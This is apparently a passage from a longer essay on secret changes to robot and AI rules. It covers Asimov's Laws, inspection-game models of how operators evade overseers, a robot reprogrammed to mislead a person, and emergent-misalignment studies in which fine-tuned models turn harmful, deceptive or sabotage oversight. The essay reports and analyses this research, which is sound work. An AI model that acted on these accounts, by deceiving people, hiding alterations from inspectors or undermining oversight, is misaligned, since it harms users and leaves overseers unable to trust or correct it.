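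*Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article by Roger Clarke (1993) in *IEEE Computer*, examined the Laws' implications for information technology. Clarke regards the Laws as primarily a literary device, whose apparent inconsistencies and ambiguities gave Asimov conflicts for a great many stories. But he also thinks that Asimov, by working through these conflicts, revealed problems that real roboticists might later face when they try to write rules for intelligent machines.

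If Asimov kept the Laws because they went wrong in interesting ways, we can learn little from their failures about how often a carefully chosen rule would fail. Writers also need the secret to come out, since a cover-up that nobody discovers gives them no ending. A reader who learned about covert deployment only from fiction would probably overestimate both how often it leads to disaster and how often somebody finds out.

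Stories can also support opposite conclusions. In 1947, the year of "Little Lost Robot", Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands", in which robots must "guard men from harm". They do this so thoroughly that people may no longer do anything risky, and eventually have almost nothing left to do. In Asimov's story the danger comes from dropping a robot's duty to rescue people, while in Williamson's it comes from enforcing that duty fully. Both stories are coherent, but an engineer who has read them still doesn't know which danger is greater for a particular machine.

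### Objections from engineers and philosophers

Some critics object to treating the Laws as a guide to real machines at all. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (1991), the novelist Robert J. Sawyer responded to readers who thought the Laws were guiding research on artificial intelligence by flatly denying it. Yet people can be very attached to the Laws. When Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and the systems engineer David Woods published an alternative set, Murphy reported in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009) that the hate mail had already started.

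In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) object that the stories mostly have the robot make the moral decision. They accept that this "functional morality" makes entertaining stories, but say it neglects "operational morality", which connects a robot's actions to the decisions and investments of the people who design, commission, deploy and handle it. Moral Machines' *Beyond Asimov* (2009) quotes them explaining that their own laws take a "systems approach" and remind developers of their legal and professional responsibilities. Murphy and Woods also want robots to respond to people and be able to hand over control smoothly.

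In *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be*, an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Tom Sorell (2017) observes that humans cannot break Asimov's Laws, because the laws apply only to robots. He is discussing who is responsible when a military drone kills someone, but the gap matters just as much for covert deployment. General Kallner and U.S. Robots do not break the Three Laws when they remove half of the first one, and neither does Leebig when he designs his ships.

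Sorell also gives an honest reason to want a weaker First Law. An elderly person may decide that a steep walk is worth the risk of a fall. A care robot that respected this decision would violate the inaction clause, but Sorell thinks the robot should respect it if the person is competent and the likely injury is minor. The example supports changing the rule, but it doesn't support keeping the change secret, since a manufacturer could make this exception openly.

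A defender of the stories can accept most of this criticism. The Three Laws don't bind the people around the robot, but "Little Lost Robot" and *RoboCop* are largely about which of those people wanted the change, paid for it and kept quiet. This is close to the operational morality that Murphy and Woods found missing. They themselves say that Asimov used the Laws to explore how badly people and robots can cope together when a situation changes. Their objection is therefore a stronger argument against copying the Laws into a machine than against learning from the plots.

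The summary of *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Intelligent Systems, 2016) argues that both Asimov's laws and Murphy and Woods's alternative laws wrongly assume that a robot can make moral decisions, when these decisions depend on the human and the machine together. This is a slightly odd criticism of Murphy and Woods, who had criticised Asimov for something very similar.

### Turning stories into test questions

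*SciFi-Benchmark*, introduced earlier in the discussion of robot constitutions, uses fiction more modestly, as a source of difficult situations for testing AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton began with 824 works, including films, novels, television series and 95 scientific books. They asked a language model to recall moments when a robot or an AI made a decision, describe the situation without the characters' names, and invent better and worse alternatives to that decision. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

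People checked only a small part of this material. Three raters labelled 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, including *2001* and "Runaround". The main results use the 189 answers on which all three raters agreed, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably favours easier cases.

The decisions that the machines made in the original works matched the raters' judgment 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a current model at the time, matched it 79.4% of the time with no written rules and 95.8% with the best set of rules. The researchers take this as a sign that modern models are much better aligned with human values than fictional machines. The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the fictional machines were scored only on the action they took, in plots that often depend on a bad decision. The model had to label each proposed answer as acceptable or not, which is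 easier than behaving well, and random guessing would have been right about half the time.

The 95.8% came from Asimov's Three Laws after one round of automatic amendments. In the "adversary" condition, with good and bad swapped, the same amended Laws scored only 45.0%, while the original Three Laws scored 70.9%. A different set of 128 rules, about 309,000 characters long, scored highest in that condition, at 92.3%, and scored 91.5% in the ordinary condition. The paper's abstract gives 95.8% and 92.3% together, so a reader could easily assume that one constitution achieved both.

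Relying on a model's memory caused some errors. In the question based on *The Terminator*, the military AI Skynet decides to launch a nuclear strike to preserve life, whereas in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself. The researchers argue that such errors hardly matter, because an invented dilemma can test a model just as well as a remembered one. That seems right for a test of judgment, but the errors make the benchmark poor evidence about the stories themselves. Already knowing many of the plots may also have helped the model.

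Fiction's emphasis on conflict also affected the rules. The model used Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* to derive a rule that allowed a robot to use violence against humans in immediate self-defence. The automatic amendments eventually ruled out self-defence that puts a human at risk. The researchers also warn that stories may draw attention away from "more mundane safety or ethical challenges".

They also had a model tag the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common tag was misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). None of the ten most common tags refers to a person secretly changing the machine's rules. But the tags describe the machine's reasons, so HAL could be tagged "conflicting goals" without any record of the officials who gave it the secret order. Even a perfect count would measure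 only what writers like to write about.

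## Models of why operators break rules and what inspectors catch

In stories about altered robots, each operator has a particular motive and each inspector has a blind spot. The inspection game, a small mathematical model from economics and political science, reduces these motives and blind spots to a few numbers. A reader can change one number and calculate how the operator and inspector should respond.

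### The inspection game

Take a warehouse manager who can switch off a robot's speed limit, and a safety inspector who can check the robot or skip the visit. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. Four amounts matter, say in thousands of dollars a month:

- g: the operator's gain from breaking the rule
- F: the penalty the operator pays if the overseer catches the violation
- c: the cost of an inspection to the overseer
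- h: the value of a catch to the overseer, for example because it prevents injuries

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator breaks the rule | Operator: g − F. Overseer: h − c | Operator: g. Overseer: 0 |
| Operator complies | Operator: 0. Overseer: −c | Operator: 0. Overseer: 0 |

The penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule, because otherwise the operator would break it even if certain to be caught. Catching a violation also has to be worth more to the overseer than an inspection costs, or the overseer would never inspect.

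Under these conditions, neither side can settle on one choice. If the operator always complies, the overseer saves money by not inspecting. Without inspections, the operator breaks the rule, which makes inspecting worthwhile again, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) is for both to choose at random, with the right probabilities. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive them in two steps:

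1. Suppose the overseer inspects with probability y. Breaking the rule earns the operator g and costs F with probability y, so on average it is worth g − yF. Complying is worth 0. The operator has no reason to prefer either when y = g/F.
2. Suppose the operator breaks the rule with probability x. An inspection costs the overseer c and brings in h with probability x, so on average it is worth xh − c. Staying away is worth 0. The overseer has no reason to prefer either when x = c/h.

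With g = 10, F = 40, c = 1 and h = 20, the overseer inspects 25% of the time and the operator breaks the rule 5% of the time.

If a legislature doubles the penalty, F, to 80, the inspection rate halves to 12.5%, but the violation rate stays at 5% because it equals c/h, which does not depend on F. The heavier penalty may deter operators at first. But inspectors then find fewer violations and inspect less, until breaking the rule is as attractive as before, because a 12.5% chance of losing 80 is the same average loss as a 25% chance of losing 40.

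Only the overseer's costs and rewards affect the violation rate. Suppose that monitoring checksums of a robot's safety settings, as OSHA recommends to employers, cuts the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5. The violation rate then falls to 2.5%, and the inspection rate doesn't change. An auditor who might lose a client by reporting a violation gains less from catching one. If this lowers the value of a catch from 20 to 2, and an inspection still costs 1, operators break the rule half the time.

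### Tsebelis and his critics

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to attack a common way of thinking about punishment. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker had argued, as Spengler of the University of York summarizes it, that a maximum penalty with minimum effort at detection deters crime best. Tsebelis (1989) replied in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that people who argue this way treat the police like the weather. Someone without an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone goes out. But a driver's chance of being caught speeding depends on the police, who respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis called the mistake of ignoring this response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaves as if he were alone until he finds a footprint.

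Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries. In equilibrium, neither larger fines nor rewards for good behaviour make firms comply more often, because the agency responds by inspecting less. A government that wants fewer violations has to change the agency's incentives. As evidence, he cited a 1978 review that found no rigorous confirmation that heavier penalties deter crime. He called this support indirect, and it is fairly weak, because the studies of the time could have missed a real but modest effect.

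Other political scientists objected to the set-up in an exchange with Tsebelis (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players are too few. Tsebelis defended his analysis. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

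Ishikawa and Fontanari defend heavy penalties in a different way. They simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who tend to copy better-paid peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection would rise and fall in cycles, with average crime still at c/h. In a small population, chance can wipe out crime at the low point of a cycle. This is likely when penalties are either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and penalties in between are the least effective.

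This result depends on two questionable assumptions. People in the simulation only copy each other, so once the last criminal is gone, nobody can start committing crimes again. The model also divides everyone's chance of switching strategies by the largest payoff difference in the game, so a higher fine on citizens makes inspectors slower to learn, though it is hard to see why it would. When inspectors are extremely scarce, which is probably the more realistic case for robots, the effect of the penalty disappears again.

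Experiments with people support part of Tsebelis's argument. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), some of the 196 participants could steal money from each other, and others could pay to catch them. Higher punishment made the inspectors inspect less, as the game predicts, but it also reduced stealing. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), with 200 participants, larger rewards for inspectors reduced stealing, as the game predicts, but also made inspectors work harder, which it does not predict. People seem to respond to their own incentives as well as to those of their opponents. The 2009 experiment also suggests that they learn slowly in these situations. Tsebelis accepted that a higher penalty could work in the short run, which may be most of what a regulator cares about if a robot model is only on sale for a few years.

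### Announcing the inspection rate

An overseer can reduce violations from 5% to zero by committing to an inspection rate in advance instead of deciding each month whether to inspect. Suppose it makes a public, binding commitment to a rate of 26%, only slightly higher than before. Breaking the rule is then worth 10 − 0.26 × 40 = −0.4 to the operator, so the operator always complies.

The overseer also loses less with a fixed rate. Suppose that h, the value of a catch, is the harm it prevents, so the overseer loses 20 from each unnoticed violation. In the original equilibrium it loses an average of 1 a month whether it inspects, which costs 1, or doesn't, which carries a 5% chance of losing 20. With the fixed rate it spends 0.26 a month and suffers no violations. A heavier penalty helps here too, since with F = 80 a rate of 13% would be enough and the overseer would spend half as much.

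Tsebelis considered police who choose their enforcement rate first. He expected the equilibrium to stay the same, arguing that once the public obeyed the law, the police would want to enforce it less. This holds if the police can change their rate later. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must keep to a schedule announced in advance. The inspector commits to the same random schedule as in the game without commitment, but now the inspected party complies for as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector does better.

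The condition "for as long as any inspections remain" is important. Suppose an overseer has one inspection to use in two months, the operator notices every visit, and an operator caught breaking the rule loses as much as an undetected violation would have earned. By von Stengel's formula, the overseer should visit in the first month with probability one third. If it visits then, the operator can safely break the rule in the second month. So a fixed number of visits protects less well than a fixed probability of a visit every month, regardless of earlier visits.

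The overseer announces the inspection rate but keeps the dates secret. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) consider inspections that can raise false alarms and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspected party that knows the procedures in advance will still comply.

A promise to inspect at a set rate is hard to keep. If it works, inspectors find nothing month after month, and somebody will eventually propose cutting their budget. Writing the rate into law, or letting an outside body draw the inspection dates by lot, would make the promise harder to break.

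Operators also have to know the detection rate, and they don't seem to infer it from the penalty. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 participants in groups of three. One person could take a donation meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%. The potential taker saw the penalty but not this probability. When a person rather than a computer had set the penalty, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities for higher penalties, the opposite of what the inspection game would suggest. Potential takers' average guesses about detection hardly changed with the penalty, but heavier penalties still reduced taking.

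The enforcers got no money for a catch and each group played only once, so the experiment is a poor test of long-run behavior in the inspection game. It also provides little evidence about very heavy penalties that people choose deliberately, because people chose the highest penalty in only 4 of the 151 groups where they set it. But it suggests that an overseer who relies on commitment should publish the inspection rate as well as the fine.

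### When inspections miss things

The calculations so far assume that an inspection always reveals a violation. The model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) drops this assumption. Let s be the probability that an inspection catches an altered machine. The operator's expected penalty shrinks from yF to ysF, so deterrence needs an inspection rate of g/(sF). A catch also becomes less likely, so the equilibrium violation rate rises to c/(sh). With the original numbers:

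| Test quality s | Overseer inspects | Operator breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of the time | 5% of the time |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.2 | always | always |

When s is below 0.25, the formula gives more than one inspection per opportunity, which is impossible. At s = 0.2, an operator who breaks the rule every month gains 10 a month and pays an average of 8 in penalties. Inspecting is still worthwhile for the overseer because it catches one violation in five, but it no longer deters anyone. Below s = 0.05, inspecting costs the overseer more than it is worth.

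When s = 0.2, doubling the penalty to F = 80 lowers the violation rate from 100% to 25%, with an inspection rate of 62.5%. Tsebelis's result therefore applies only where the overseer can already deter the operator. Where the overseer cannot, a higher penalty may make deterrence possible.

In the model, s is a fixed property of the test, but an operator can often lower it. U.S. Robots did so by leaving serial numbers off the Nestors, and Nestor 10 lowered it further by copying the others. If an operator hides an alteration well enough to push s below 0.25, the frequency of inspections no longer matters to that operator.

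### Finding a few altered machines among many

Even a good test can accuse mostly innocent machines if altered ones are rare. Suppose Calvin had a test that flags an altered robot 95% of the time (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a normal one 5% of the time. She applies it to all 63 robots, one of which is altered:

- The altered robot contributes 0.95 flags on average.
- The 62 normal robots contribute 62 × 0.05 = 3.1 flags.
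- A flagged robot is therefore the altered one with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 3.1), or about 23%.

The test would still have been useful, because destroying only the flagged robots would have cost about $120,000 on average, instead of $1.9 million for all 63. But there would have been a 5% chance that the altered robot passed and left on the ship. Testing the flagged robots again would have raised the chance that a flagged robot was the altered one from 23% to about 85%, but only if the errors were independent. They might not be, since a normal robot with an odd manner could fail both times for the same reason.

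Overseers of larger fleets usually can't test everything. If a company hides 12 altered robots in a fleet of 1,000, and an inspector picks 50 at random and examines each with a perfect test, each altered robot has a 95% chance of not being picked. The chance that the inspector misses all 12 is 950/1,000 × 949/999 × ... × 939/989, or about 54%. If the test catches only half of the altered robots it examines, the inspector would find none about 74% of the time.

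The inspector would need to examine about 220 robots to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 12, again with a perfect test. If the flaw were in the design, examining one robot would be enough. Random sampling also requires a complete list, because if the company leaves the 12 robots off it, the inspector will miss them however large the sample is.

### Competition

The gain from breaking a rule, which the inspection game treats as fixed, can depend on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

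Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

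Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races lowering its safety level adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1.

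With μ = 2 and hostility e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, which makes a disaster 60% likely. Halving the five teams' hostility raises the safety level to 0.8 and lowers the risk to 20%.

Knowing teams' capabilities makes the race in the model more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if both teams know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leading team that sees a rival close behind. The information in the model is about capability, so this result is not a reason to keep an overseer from learning which safety rules a company has dropped. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

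The race has only one winner and no overseer, so its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But competitive pressure also matters in the inspection game. Suppose a warehouse operator would lose a contract to a competitor with faster robots, which raises the value of breaking the rule from 10 to 30. The overseer's announced inspection rate of 26% would no longer deter the operator, and it would have to rise above 75%.

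### Normalization of deviance

Operators in both models know when they are taking a risk, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can stop noticing. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A seal in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, so flights continued, and each safe return made similar damage look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers followed their procedures while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually changed, and they did not knowingly break safety rules to keep to the schedule.

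The shuttle's safe returns were weak evidence of safety, like Bogert's nine quiet months at Hyper Base. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If every flight had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been about 62%.

In the inspection game, this kind of learning changes the operator's gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the warehouse manager at first believes that switching off the speed limit carries a 3% chance of an accident that would cost the company 200. The expected loss of 6 reduces the gain from 10 to 4, so any inspection rate above 10% deters the manager. After a year of breaking the rule now and then without an accident, the manager puts the chance at 0.5%. The gain is now 9, and deterrence requires an inspection rate above 22.5%. An overseer who still inspects 15% of the time no longer deters the manager.

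The overseer can drift too, because a violation that has never hurt anyone seems less worth catching. If h falls from 20 to 5 as a result, the violation rate rises from 5% to 20%.

Vaughan's account explains rule-bending better than secrecy. The shuttle engineers recorded the damage and discussed it, whereas covert deployment requires somebody who knows there is something to hide. Still, people who have come to see a violation as normal may not report it, which can leave an overseer uninformed even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

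### Assumptions that fail in practice

The overseer in the inspection game knows that there is a machine to inspect and a rule that the operator might break. In covert deployment, the overseer may not know this. For example, a safety committee that believes a delivery robot is in a storeroom won't choose an inspection rate for the wards.

The operator in the game is also a single person who receives the gain and pays the penalty. In a company, a manager may collect a bonus for the faster robots while the shareholders pay the fine. If the manager loses nothing, no inspection rate will deter them, however large the company's fine. Real penalties can also be small, late or uncertain, and each lowers F.

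Finally, the game assumes that a catch is worth the same whenever it happens. In practice, an inspector who finds an altered machine after a year can stop further harm but can't undo the injuries it has already caused. A long disclosure lag therefore makes a catch less valuable, and in this model violations increase when a catch is less valuable.

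## Experiments on altering a machine's rules and on delegating dishonesty

Under the inspection game's assumptions, an operator can break a safety rule whenever it is advantageous, and the machine otherwise works as before. The game also leaves out the operator's conscience. Experimenters have examined each of these points using small robots, language models and paid volunteers.

### One changed line

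Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, asked how hard it would be to turn an ethical robot into an unethical one. They imagined a robot called Walter, which can see through the cups, helping a person play a shell game against a swindler. An ethical Walter points out the cup with the ball and stops the player from choosing the wrong one.

They staged a version of this with two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one of them correct. A red robot stood in for the human and walked towards one button without knowing which was right. A blue robot knew the answer and ran a module called the Ethical Layer about once a second:

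1. The module lists five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right one, point at the left one, or point at the right one.
2. It predicts where both robots would end up after each action. It infers the "human's" target from the direction of walking, and it assumes that the human will follow any pointing.
3. It scores the outcomes and carries out the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2.

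The score depends on the final distance d from the wrong button, in metres:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, standing a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and standing a metre away scores more than 0.99. The module calculates one score for the human and another for the robot, and a single line of code determines which score the robot tries to maximise.

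| What the robot maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The human's score (helpful) | Doesn't interfere | Points at the correct button |
| Its own score (competitive) | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| The human's score with a minus sign (aggressive) | Points at the wrong button | Does nothing |

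The minus sign makes the robot choose actions that lower the human's score. Suppose the human is heading for the correct button. If the robot does nothing, the human will score about 1, which counts as −1 for the robot. If the robot points at the wrong button, the human will turn round and score 0.08, which counts as −0.08. Because −0.08 is higher than −1, the robot misleads the human.

Vanderelst and Winfield show only three runs of each situation, but more would add little because the behaviour follows from the formula. A bigger limitation is that no person took part. The red robot always followed Walter's pointing, so the deception could not fail, whereas a person might stop trusting Walter after losing twice. The researchers had also written the code themselves and knew which line to change.

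Their more general argument is that a robot has to predict what people want and will do in order to help them, and it can use the same predictions to compete with them or mislead them. Making a robot better at understanding people therefore makes altering it more dangerous but no harder. The aggressive Nao was exactly as capable as the helpful one, whereas the modified robots at Hyper Base lost the duty to rescue people.

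Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring a robot to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if authentication fails. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent unethical robots and that regulation and legislation are needed, because people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour.

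The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the alteration is easy for someone with access to the code, but it doesn't test whether a law would stop that person. The conclusion may also be too pessimistic about the server. An automatic check might well deter a warehouse manager who wants faster robots for the Christmas rush, even if it wouldn't stop a determined hacker. It would also make inspections cheaper. But the server could confirm only that a robot's rules match the registered ones, so it would be little use against a manufacturer that registers bad rules.

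Later work suggests that written rules can be another partial defence. In Sermanet and colleagues' adversary tests, they largely compensated for a model's corrupted judgment. The Nao had no separate rules, because a single score served as both its judgment and its rule. But someone who can alter a robot's judgment may also be able to alter its written rules.

### Does a narrow change stay narrow?

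The change to the Nao did exactly what the researchers wanted because that line of code controlled only one behaviour. Language models have no equivalent line of code. A company usually changes a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which affects the same network that produces all its other answers. Bogert and Calvin disagreed about a similar problem at Hyper Base.

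In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended violence or argued for wiping out humanity, although the training examples contained nothing of the sort. They called this effect, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior more broadly, emergent misalignment.

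The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the altered model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better estimate. As a control, the team fine-tuned a model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect.

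Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced emergent misalignment with other kinds of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. With health advice, the model became misaligned when only a quarter of the dataset was bad, but with insecure code it took three quarters.

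The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model no bad examples to copy. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. When the scores favoured wrong answers, the model became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. The operator of a covertly deployed system could cause this by accident, by rewarding a result that the model can reach most easily by cheating. In a preliminary study of models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment, but the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

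### Why it might spread

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for misalignment in language models that, unlike Calvin's theory, does not involve resentment. They examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns. One pattern, normally active when the model processes speech by morally questionable characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the altered models made such answers less frequent.

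They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such advice, and that character has other bad habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence for this. When the researchers blocked a small set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the same patterns to an untouched model, it became misaligned without any fine-tuning.

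If this explanation is right, the effect of a change on a model's other behavior depends partly on what the change implies about the character of someone who would behave that way. A model that learns to write insecure code for unsuspecting users is learning to act like someone who harms the people he works for, while one that learns a harmless exception might not change elsewhere at all.

This also limits the comparison with Hyper Base. Betley's team taught a model to do something bad, while U.S. Robots only removed a duty to do something good. A closer comparison is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues scored it at 7% misaligned, but its bad answers fell in a few narrow areas and didn't show general misalignment. Bogert could cite this in his favour, though one of those areas was suggesting suicide to vulnerable users.

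### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve openly available models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences that did not lead towards a harmful ending, and compared how versions of each model fine-tuned on insecure and secure code completed them. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone he trusted. In the completion by one model's secure version, the speaker ended the friendship, while in the insecure version's completion he went after the person with a gun.

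GPT-4o became misaligned again. The other twelve models were each trained twice, and only two became misaligned both times. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Three others became misaligned in only one run. Tests on small models alone would have made training on insecure code look fairly harmless.

The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their other behaviour measurably worsened. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The researchers conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But they counted it as avoided if the difference from the secure version was not statistically significant, so a small change could have gone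 unnoticed.

Their own test with reckless medical advice is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. All twelve models became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the skill. This is partly because questions about harm and safety are close to the subject of the training. But other kinds of advice can have large effects too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to keep a narrow change from spreading, but found no strong case of a model that learned its task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

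Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a different objection. They trained one model alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice made it misaligned, and about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment so thoroughly that more bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had also reported that fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed the misalignment from GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues did not test that case, but their result is a good reason to check whether such fixes last.

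Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment. Most have a language model grade another model's answers to a short list of questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, left out test items on the subject of the training, and measured how much worse each model became as a share of the largest decline possible. Matching models trained on good answers barely changed.

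The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the least affected model, to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, the most affected. Ministral had also lost some of its general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the researchers think their method of fine-tuning may have had less effect on it. They found no clear relationship between score and model size, but none of their models had more than 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about much larger ones.

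After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, but the longer test showed that they had become noticeably more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. When two altered models had identical scores on the original questions, they usually still differed substantially in at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

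Calvin was therefore right that a narrow change can affect a machine's behaviour in general, and that the person making the change may not expect it, though often, as Bogert said, there is no measurable general effect. An operator has to test to find out which case applies, and a short test may miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after common remedies, such as mixing in harmless examples, a model can pass standard tests and still be misaligned in particular contexts.

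### Do people cheat more through a machine?

In all of these experiments, somebody has already decided to alter a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the decision itself in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asking whether people who would not lie themselves would let a machine lie for them.

Participants took a standard test of honesty. They saw ten die rolls and received a bonus of one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting a six every time raised the bonus from 35 to 60 cents.

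In the first study, with 597 people in the United States, some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 3, report a 3". Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half of those with the option did. The results for people who delegated were very similar in both studies:

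| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose the training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if it is a 3, report a 6" has plainly told the machine to lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a wish and left the machine to work out the lie. More people cheated when writing explicit rules than the researchers had expected, so having a machine make the false report may make people feel slightly less dishonest even when the instruction is blatant.

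Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have been classified as honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. With the training examples, random choice would have given 33%. The classification probably exaggerates the gap between the methods, but it doesn't fully account for it, because the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories. They also held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial.

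### Who obeys a dishonest request?

An operator who wants something dishonest done often has to ask an employee, and the employee may refuse. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

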